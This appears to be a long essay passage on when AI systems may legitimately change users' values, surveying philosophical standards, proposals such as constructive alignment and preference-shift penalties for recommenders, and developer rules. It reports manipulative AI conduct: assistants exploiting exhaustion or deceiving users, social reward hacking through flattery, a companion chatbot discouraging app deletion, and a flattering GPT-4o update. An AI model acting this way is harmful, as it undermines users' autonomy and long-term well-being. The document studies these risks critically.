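The second premise rests on examples of three people who come to love jazz. (In Schwartz's terms, loving jazz is a taste rather than a value, but the contrast between the examples applies to values too.) Daniel falls asleep at a concert that his friend adores. Suspecting that he is missing something, he listens to jazz for several weeks and eventually loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so if Elsa's change is objectionable and Daniel's isn't, the difference must be in how they came to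 love it. Ammann argues that the difference is *self-determination*. Daniel chose to explore jazz and could have stopped at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to choose or to stop.

Finley's case is harder to judge. A recommendation algorithm shows Finley video after video about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley never set out to explore anything, and the algorithm served the company's interests, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann concludes that this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

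A system can prevent a legitimate change without anyone noticing. Suppose Daniel had asked an assistant for something to do on Friday nights and it had suggested only things he already liked. He wouldn't have complained, because he wouldn't have known what he was missing. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people who adopt a simple measure of something they value, such as a daily step count for health, tend to stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. An assistant that works from a fixed list of a person's values could narrow their attention in the same way across most of their life.

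### One change, judged four ways

Self-determination is one possible standard. To compare it with others, suppose the woman who moved for the job talks to an assistant most evenings for a year. She rates achievement 6 at the start and 4 at the end, by which time she has stopped applying for promotion. The table shows four ways this could have happened and whether the change would be legitimate under each standard.

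| What happened | Her values at the start | Her approval at the end | The process | Ideal reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asked what she would do with free evenings. She tried leaving work at five, and liked it | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The assistant told her, wrongly, that managers at her firm never see their families | No | Yes, until she learns the truth | No | Not if the truth would restore her ambition |
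| The firm passed her over twice, and each time the assistant agreed that the job wasn't worth having | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| The assistant learned that she was easiest to sway when exhausted, and chose those nights to criticise her career | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

She would reject all four changes by the values she started with, but she approves of all four afterward, at least for a while. So neither her initial values nor her later approval can be used to distinguish a change that came from experimenting with free evenings from one that came from deception.

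### Present values

The best case for judging a change in values by the values a person holds before it comes from Derek Parfit, and Pettigrew retells it in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document that will give the peasants his estates when he inherits them. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise because the older man is, in a morally important sense, a different person from the one she made it to, and so can't release her from it.

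Suppose that on the first evening the woman had told her assistant to try to change her mind if she ever lost interest in her career, and then, a year later, told it to forget the instruction. By Parfit's reasoning it should keep arguing with her, but few people would want to live with such an assistant. The nobleman's case may persuade us mainly because he was going to give land to the poor. If a greedy young man had made his wife promise never to let him become generous, hardly anyone would want her to keep that promise.

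A person's initial values are also the product of earlier influences. The woman may have become so ambitious only because of the sales board beside the lift, and a system that protected her ambition would be protecting her employer's influence. Carroll and colleagues' initial reward has the same weakness. A person's present values can also include a wish to change them. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have this effect. Because Giang values seriousness but also wants to value it less, his present values don't settle whether he should see more of her.

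### Later approval

Perhaps the woman's own opinion at the end of the year should decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a similar standard for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. He argues that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. The standard works well when people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as a road sign does. But in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) identifies cases in which the nudge itself produces the later preference.

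Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example about Mary, who starts by default on a cheap Bronze health plan, likes it and has no wish to switch. Had she started on an expensive Gold plan, she would have liked that just as much, so her approval is no basis for choosing between the two defaults. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever option they chose.

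Pettigrew shows that approval can even favour the worse outcome. A laboratory offers two menus. On the first, people take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then they eat the sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then they eat the ice cream. The ratings below are invented.

| Menu | Rating of lemon sorbet | Rating of chocolate ice cream | What the diner gets | Glad of the dessert afterwards? |
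|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A, then sorbet | 8 | 10 | 8 | No, the ice cream would have been better |
| Pill B, then ice cream | −10 | −8 | −8 | Yes, the sorbet would have been worse |

The diner should clearly choose the first menu, even though only the second would leave her glad that she didn't have the other dessert. Approval compares what a person got with the alternative, and she rates both after her values have changed. An assistant could therefore win the woman's approval by teaching her to despise ambitious people, without making her life any better.

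A stricter version of the standard requires *reflective endorsement*, meaning that a person approves of her new values after considering how she came to hold them. This would probably rule out the change caused by the false claim about managers. But the cult may have taught Elsa to see her treatment as a rescue, and then she would endorse that too. Approval is weaker evidence that a change was legitimate when the influence was more thorough.

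Regret is better evidence, because someone who regrets an influence has at least not been led to approve of it. But it doesn't prove wrongdoing. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh knows that writing a novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it, even though nobody would have wronged her.

### Wanting only what is within reach

In the third version of the case, the woman stopped wanting a promotion after failing to get one. Jon Elster called preferences like hers *adaptive preferences* in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, because the fox doesn't choose to change his mind and doesn't know why he has.

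Elster suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by checking whether the old preference returns when the option does. If the firm offers the woman the promotion after all and she eagerly accepts, she had been consoling herself. If she declines, she may have learned that she prefers free evenings, although a very thorough adaptation would also lead her to decline.

Martha Nussbaum argued that a test of this kind isn't enough, because people can adapt to injustice for their whole lives. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for years, was paid less than the men, and accepted this as the way things were. Jayamma had no earlier preference for equal pay that could return. Nussbaum held that a person's present wants and later approval don't determine what she is owed. She also thought some adaptation is harmless, as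 when a child stops wishing she could fly. To tell harmful adaptation from harmless, she relied on a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as to live in good health and to work on equal terms with others.

The list explains what is wrong in Jayamma's case better than any appeal to her preferences. But somebody has to decide what goes on it, and an assistant using it would sometimes override its user. The list also wouldn't help with the sales job, since a good life can include more or less ambition.

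### The process

Under Ammann's standard, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it came about. In a conversation, this requires at least that the assistant gives true information, that the person can refuse or turn back, and that the assistant doesn't exploit a weakness such as exhaustion. Of the four standards, only this one clearly separates the case of the free evenings from those of the false claim and the late-night criticism, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how ambitious a person should be.

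Each condition is hard to apply. Accurate information can still be slanted, like some of the AI summaries Shu and colleagues studied. People in the co-writing experiments were free to reject suggestions, but this did little for them because most didn't notice the bias. Children can't refuse most of what their parents teach them. For this reason, Ammann wants to test her account on parenting and education, and she presents it as a starting point.

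L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a deeper difficulty. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. No human can know what it is like, and anyone who becomes one will want different things afterwards. Her main real-life example is having a child. A prospective parent can't get the most important information in advance and can't turn back, so a strict reading of the conditions would make parenthood an illegitimate way to change. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which she says that even choices that bring hardship have this kind of value. This is a sensible reason for a person to choose an experience herself, but it doesn't justify an assistant making that choice for her.

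Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration* describes how a person can take charge of a change in her values that she doesn't yet fully understand. Callard distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. In the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Can We Change Values?*, for example, she says she is glad that square dancing exists but has no interest in doing it. An aspirant starts with a belief that something is valuable, or just an inkling that it is, and works towards valuing it. Ammann gives the example of someone who wants to appreciate haute cuisine before she can. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons *proleptic* because they anticipate a value that the aspirant can't yet fully see, and she thinks it is rational to act on them.

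Daniel is an aspirant, and so is the woman if she tried leaving at five because she suspected she was missing something. An assistant that helped her follow up that suspicion would have influenced her values without taking over. But aspiration can't be a requirement for legitimacy, because people also come to value things they never went looking for, through a friendship or an illness, and most of those changes are unobjectionable.

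The process standard also doesn't assess the values a person ends up with. Someone could reason honestly, with good information and no pressure, and conclude that other people's suffering doesn't matter. Even if the assistant treated him fairly, the people he harmed as a result would still have a complaint.

### Ideal reflection

One could instead ask what the woman would conclude if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had as long as she liked to think. This test works well for the false claim about managers. If her ambition would return once she knew the truth, then the change in her values depended on that claim.

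This standard works less well when no fact is in dispute. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to a related standard, people's "purified" preferences, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of options from which errors could be removed. The woman might begin her reflection with her father, who worked himself ill, or with her grandmother, who was never free to have a career. Both memories are accurate and relevant, but she could reach a different conclusion depending on which she dwelt on first.

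Nobody can carry out ideal reflection, so in practice someone has to guess its result. If the assistant does the guessing, it can justify almost any influence by claiming that the user would agree if they thought about it long enough.

### Giving every self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might reverse what he valued. He proposes that a person treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average of their ratings, rather than judge the change from one moment.

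His example is Aneri, who is choosing between work as a conservation officer, which suits her values now, and the police, where she expects to become more conformist and then to love the job. (Pettigrew takes the empirical research to show that police training causes such a change, but Bardi and colleagues found no reliable change in their recruits, so the case is best read as hypothetical.) These are his numbers:

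| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.33 |

If the future self has weight w and the other two share the rest, the police job scores:

2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w

The police job scores more than 6 when w is above ¼. With equal weights, w is ⅓ and Aneri should join the police. If she gives her future self a weight of 0.2, the police job scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

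Pettigrew sees a danger in giving every self equal weight. Suppose the same numbers describe a choice between making an oppressive society somewhat better (6 for every self) and learning to like it as it is (18 for the future self and 2 for each of the others). Learning to like it has the higher average, so adaptive preferences would become something to aim for. A persuasive assistant could make this worse. If it raised the future self's number from 18 to 42, any weight above 0.1 on the future self would favour learning to like the society.

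Pettigrew's remedy is to give a self less weight the further its relevant values are from the present self's. This blocks the assistant's strategy, because a more extreme future self counts for less, but it also moves the method back towards judging by present values, with the drawbacks described above. The method also needs a common scale for comparing different selves' ratings, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether there is one.

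Even with the right weights, the average is a guide for someone deciding about her own future. It can't be used to show that what an assistant did to her without asking was legitimate, because deception and honest conversation could produce the same three numbers.

### The case for fixed values

There is a serious argument that a person's real values should never change. Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make him enjoy killing. He will refuse, because he cares about other people now and can foresee what he would do if he took it. The same reasoning seems to apply to anything he values for its own sake, since he would do less for it if he stopped valuing it.

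On this view, when someone's values seem to change for the better, their deepest values have stayed the same. Ammann, who rejects the view, illustrates it with a person who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates, and loses interest when he learns that it is empty. He still likes chocolate just as much. Daniel may likewise have valued beauty all along and discovered that jazz has it. The woman may always have wanted a good life, and been mistaken about how much a career would contribute. She may even have a lasting value about how to change, such as wanting to be moved by good reasons and not by tricks. If the view is right, an AI system should help people work out their deepest values and correct their mistakes about how to serve them, but should not try to change those values.

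The evidence supports part of this. The Dutch panel suggests that most adults have a fairly stable hierarchy of values, and much of what looks like value change, in research on AI and elsewhere, is a change of belief.

Ammann replies that anyone can explain away any change by positing a deeper value that stayed the same. If Garry comes to love poetry, one can say he was seeking pleasure all along, but one could have said the same if he had taken up jazz, so the explanation predicts nothing. She also argues that people keep meeting situations they had never considered. If every response came from a fixed value, they would already need a view, at some level, on things they had no way to imagine.

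The experiments on how people construct preferences strengthen her reply. Maio and Olson's students changed their ratings simply because they gave reasons for them, and most of Howes and Gifford's participants changed theirs when the details of the case changed. A woman can care deeply about both her career and her partner even if there is no fact about how many evenings with him a promotion is worth. She partly creates the answer when she has to decide, and an assistant that takes part in the decision may help create it.

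The experiments don't show that people have no fixed core. They mostly involved students' ratings and small choices, and someone whose priorities vary from case to case may still never come to enjoy cruelty. The fact that values change also doesn't show that they should. A defender of fixed values can agree that people are muddled but argue that they should reflect until they aren't, then keep the values they reach.

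The process standard depends on people continuing to object to deception. If the assistant gradually persuaded the woman that deception doesn't matter, she would lose the value that let her object to anything else it did. So anyone who judges changes by how they came about has a reason to treat that value as close to fixed, even if all other values may change.

### Why no assistant can be neutral

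An assistant can't simply leave people's values alone. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people shifted briefly towards personal focus after talking to chatbots that had instructions not to promote any value. An assistant that only reflects a user's existing values pulls her back towards her past, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model. One that refuses to discuss her career leaves her manager and the board beside the lift to influence her instead. Mary's health plan presents the same difficulty, because without a default some people would never get round to choosing a plan.

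Even when some influence is unavoidable, some kinds are better than others. A shop has to put something at a child's eye level, but putting bread there is different from putting sweets there so that children will scream for them. Similarly, when a woman asks an assistant about a promotion, it has to mention some consideration first. It might start with the one that most people in her position find useful, or with the one that has worked on her before, late at night, because that keeps her talking. Both will influence her, but she could learn how the assistant chose the first and still be content to use it, while the second would probably stop working once she knew how it was chosen.

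The effects also differ in size and in how easily she can undo them. An opening that slightly sways one decision matters less than one that does so every evening for a year, and a suggestion to try leaving at five for a month is easier to reverse than advice to resign. A fair assessment therefore compares an assistant's influence with that of the other assistants its makers could have built, and with whatever would shape her values if she didn't use one, since something would influence her either way.

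## Proposals for building systems that take part in value formation

An assistant that can't avoid influencing people's values could still keep its influence within limits. Kanwal and Tran propose a way to do this, called *constructive alignment*. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want. Kanwal and Tran assume that the system changes what people want while it works, whereas most alignment work treats what people want as fixed. Their assumption makes alignment a problem for control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a changing process within bounds.

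They start from three claims about preferences, a word they use for everything from passing wants to values. Preferences are *layered*. The woman who moved for the job may want to finish a report tonight, have promotion as a goal, think of herself as a good daughter, and value both achievement and other people's welfare. Preferences are also *dynamic*, changing with age, mood, circumstances and a person's own choices. And they are *constructed*, because people partly form them while choosing, using tools and answering questions. The evidence supports all three claims. But wants can change within an hour, while most adults' values change little in ten years, so a limit on influence that suits one layer may be useless for another.

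### A person as part of the system

The model describes each step of an interaction with five quantities:

- x, the state of the world, including the person's circumstances
- θ, her preferences in every layer
- b, her beliefs about the world
- a, the AI system's action, such as the content of an answer
- m, the structure of the interaction, such as how the system frames options or asks for input

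Together they determine the probability of what comes next:

P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

The earlier model of Bob and the conspiracy theories combined beliefs and preferences in θ. Separating them helps in cases like the false claim about managers, where the woman's belief changes first and her ambition follows. Separating a from m helps assign responsibility, because training determines what the system does, while designers and institutions decide things like whether an app opens with a question or a list of suggestions.

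The system's goal is to maximise the person's true well-being over the whole period. Nobody can observe that directly, so the system has to estimate it from what she says and does, which it may have influenced. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow only policies that meet five requirements.

| Requirement | What the system has to do | What researchers can measure today |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between her layers of preference below a limit | Conflict over a single decision, roughly |
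| Reflective endorsement | Keep her dissatisfaction, looking back, below a limit | Regret, but not whether the system produced her approval |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences near the course they would take under a reference policy | Average effects on groups, but rarely effects on one person |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that her preferences depend on | Fairly well, where a fact is easy to check |
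| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants | Hardly at all |

For *inner coherence*, the system adds up the conflict at each step, possibly counting later steps less. Suppose that on a given weekend the woman would visit her sick mother with a probability of 70% if she followed her values, but only 20% if she followed her momentary wants. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one measure of conflict that Kanwal and Tran suggest, can range from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (complete opposition), and here it is about 0.19. It is unclear how anyone would get the two probabilities. The assistant could also remove the conflict by persuading her to stop caring about her mother. And a strict limit on conflict would count against aspirants, who are bound to feel some.

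*Reflective endorsement* uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so it has the weaknesses of using later approval as a standard. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could ask about a longer period instead, which would at least detect approval that soon fades.

*Bounded influence* compares her average expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy. It limits both the sum of the gaps over time and the gap at each step. Kanwal and Tran describe the per-step limit as a limit on speed, but as written it limits size. If that limit is 0.3, a system that shifts her by 0.3 in one evening passes, while one that shifts her by 0.1 a year fails in the fourth year. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Because the comparison uses averages, a system equally likely to push her one point towards achievement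 or one point away from it would show no gap.

A company also couldn't check this limit for each user, because at the average reliability of Schwartz's nineteen scores, one person's score on one value would have to change by about 1.5 standard deviations before researchers could be confident that the change wasn't measurement error. A randomised trial could still estimate the average effect on a large group before the company releases a system.

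*Epistemic integrity* is the easiest of the five to test. The conspiracy experiments already measured beliefs before and after a conversation. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about learning changed the students' educational preferences. But the requirement covers only factual errors, so an accurate summary with a political slant would pass.

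Kanwal and Tran give no formula for *empowerment*. Engineers usually define it as how strongly an agent's actions affect the states it can reach. An assistant unsure whether a woman wants to leave her job might suggest unpaid leave before resignation, since she could still return. Kanwal and Tran would also count the beliefs and preferences open to her in future, but nobody knows how to count those.

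This proposal is a sketch with no experiment, and others would have to choose the distances, limits and reference policy. A simpler version for recommenders has been tested in simulation.

### Penalties for moving people off course

Carroll and colleagues proposed that, before deploying a new recommender, developers estimate how it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers the preferences that would explain those choices, then simulates how they would develop under the new recommender. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

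Carroll and colleagues then score each recommender three times. The first score is ordinary engagement, judged by the preferences users have at each moment. The second judges the same content by users' starting preferences, and the third by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They call these last preferences "natural" because random recommendations approximate having no recommender. Adding the second and third scores to the training objective penalises a recommender for content that only the users it has changed would like.

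The result depends on what a random recommender would show. The app could either serve the woman's taste for family films or steer her towards videos about entrepreneurs. A random recommender would also shift her tastes if most of the app's videos were about entrepreneurs, but not if most were family films. The table shows invented ratings for after any shift in her tastes is complete.

| Whose tastes supply the rating | Serve family films | Steer to entrepreneurs |
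|---|---|---|
| Hers, as this recommender leaves them | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Hers at the start | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hers after random picks, mostly entrepreneurs | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total with that reference | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Hers after random picks, mostly family films | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total with that reference | 1.8 | 1.3 |

In the first app, the penalised objective favours steering her. So a company could make almost any shift look natural by stocking enough videos that cause it.

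The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' main test made ten choices each. These are the average totals:

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
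| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the penalised long-term recommender stayed much closer to both references. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept. The high sum is less impressive than it looks because the recommender was trained to maximise it.

That test gave the recommender direct access to the simulated users, which no company would risk with real users. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders only on the learned model of users, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 with the "real" simulated users, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model overestimated how well the manipulative recommender from the first test scored by natural preferences, giving it 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The model ranked the systems correctly, so it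 could help a designer choose the safer of two recommenders, but it could not establish that either was safe.

### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticize Carroll and colleagues' method because neither reference takes account of whether the user would welcome the change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a certain film. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on good food, so a system that kept his tastes as they were would fail him.

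People have preferences about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these *preference-change preferences*. Someone may be happy to develop a taste for mushrooms by trying recipes, but object if an app instils the same taste through hidden cues.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask the user's permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would require far better predictions than anyone can make now, and people might simply click "yes". General warnings did not protect writers in the co-writing experiments, although asking for consent to a specific change might work better.

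Meta-preferences aren't always the better guide, either. If the woman vaguely wishes she liked opera but loves her family films, an app that replaced every film with an opera would make her evenings worse. Franklin and colleagues therefore say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change the meta-preference first and then change the preference with the user's apparent consent. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change, but they cite philosophical work rather than measurements to support this.

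### Tools for reflection

One way to learn what people want to value is to help them think about it. Lee and Law describe two early tools. Alina Huldtgren and colleagues built a website where people described photos and stories and matched each to a value from a list. The site then showed them which values they had chosen most often. Alina Pommeranz and colleagues had people take ten photographs with a phone app and label them with values. Huldtgren's participants struggled to understand the listed values and to connect them with their own experiences. Lee and Law conclude that a tool should ask about a particular situation, because "What matters to you?" is too general to help much.

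These studies explored designs but didn't test whether anyone's values changed. In Lee and Law's documentary study, a researcher rather than a tool asked the questions.

A chatbot can also infer values from ordinary conversation and show them to the user. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. In a two-hour interview, each participant saw a map of the topics in their chats and the values an AI system had inferred, with the evidence for each value. The system also predicted their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well for broad groups of values, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

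Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. This result reflects how persuasive the profiles were as much as how accurate they were, and the study didn't measure whether seeing the profile changed anyone's values. An assistant that relied on such a profile could pull its users towards independence and away from tradition. Letting people correct the profile would help if they noticed the errors, but a person who reads a confident explanation of how independent she is may come to agree with it.

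Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead her. The risk is greatest when she thinks of the system as a friend.

### When the system is company

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that designers should judge a system by its effect on a person over a whole relationship. They use *socioaffective alignment* to mean aligning a system with human goals while allowing for how the system and its user influence each other. The relationship can change both what the user wants and how they perceive the answers they rate.

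They describe a failure they call *social reward hacking*, in which a system uses social cues to raise a short-term score, such as conversation length, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and a companion chatbot trying to talk someone out of deleting the app, which they report Replika has done.

The proposal centres on three conflicts within a person. The first is between what she wants now and what would benefit her later. A system might sometimes make help a little harder to get so that she keeps her own skills. The second is between accepting help with a decision and making it herself. The third is between the comfort of an AI companion and her need for other people. Someone used to a companion that never disagrees may find human friendships more difficult.

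Kirk and colleagues don't say how a system should settle these conflicts, and they didn't test a system designed this way. But Kirk's later trials of relationship-seeking models suggest that measuring enjoyment as well as attachment can detect one kind of failure. A company that measured only how often people returned could have counted those models as a success.

### What developers say they will do

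Some developers now publish rules about influence and dependence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and shouldn't flatter them or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, but also warns against moralising and paternalism.

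OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, that would have ruled out the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The February 2025 version, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says instead that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. This allows honest argument, but someone has to judge what counts as an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

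These rules address many of the problems researchers have found, but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o about two months after the February 2025 version of its rules. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude new constitution* that Claude's answers may not always live up to the document. The conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" date from December 2025, a month before the constitution appeared. Repeating that analysis on later conversations would show whether such verdicts have become rarer, though new models and new users could also explain a change.

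### Power over values

Whoever sets the limits and the reference policy gains some power over what people come to value. Kanwal and Tran accept that non-intervention is an inadequate reference policy when someone's current course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. But once a system may intervene to correct harmful values, somebody has to decide which values are harmful, and a government could classify dissent as one of them.

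The measuring tools add to this power. A model that predicts how a recommender will shift people could help a company shift them further if its engineers rewarded those shifts instead of penalising them. A profile of someone's values can help a manipulative adviser as well as an honest one.

Developers' choices already attract this criticism. The law professor Yuval Shany (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*) objects that Anthropic explains little about how Claude's constitution is used in training, and avoids discussing the possible conflict between Claude's loyalty to the company and its commitment to public trust in information. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* praises the constitution but criticizes its ideals as Western and individualist, and says it covers personal autonomy more than good communities.

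Kanwal and Tran reply that designers already influence values, and that a formal model makes their choices visible. This is partly right, since critics could object to the constitution only because Anthropic had published it. But disclosure is a weak check if outsiders can't test how the system affects people.

A better reply is that a limit on influence gives whoever controls it less power than a target for people's values would. A cap on how far a system may shift users' values restrains the company in every direction, even those it considers improvements. The cap works only if the company can't choose a convenient reference to measure shifts against, as in the example of the app full of entrepreneurs, so outsiders should choose the reference or at least inspect it. Requiring people's values to be coherent would give less protection, because a company could meet the requirement by steering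 people towards whichever values were easiest to reconcile. Letting users set their own limits would spread the power more widely, though most would probably keep the default.

### Help that people ask for

Strict limits create the opposite problem. Suppose the woman asks an assistant to help her care less about work. If the limit is measured against her life without an assistant, the more the assistant helps, the further it exceeds the limit. Ashton and Franklin object to preventing all preference change because users often consent to it.

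Kanwal and Tran's version is less rigid than a ban because it allows a budget of influence and lets the reference vary with the setting. In education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change students. For the woman, the comparison might be with a good counsellor. They also think requirements should increase with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly would need few restrictions.

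Another solution is to exempt changes that a person has requested. The exemption could cover only the subject she named, so that a request for help with overwork wouldn't allow an assistant to change her politics. It could also expire unless she renewed it after a few weeks away from the assistant, to give the assistant's immediate influence time to fade. Still, the assistant might have prompted the request itself. A record of who first raised the subject would reveal the most obvious cases, but not those in which months of small suggestions had led her to ask.
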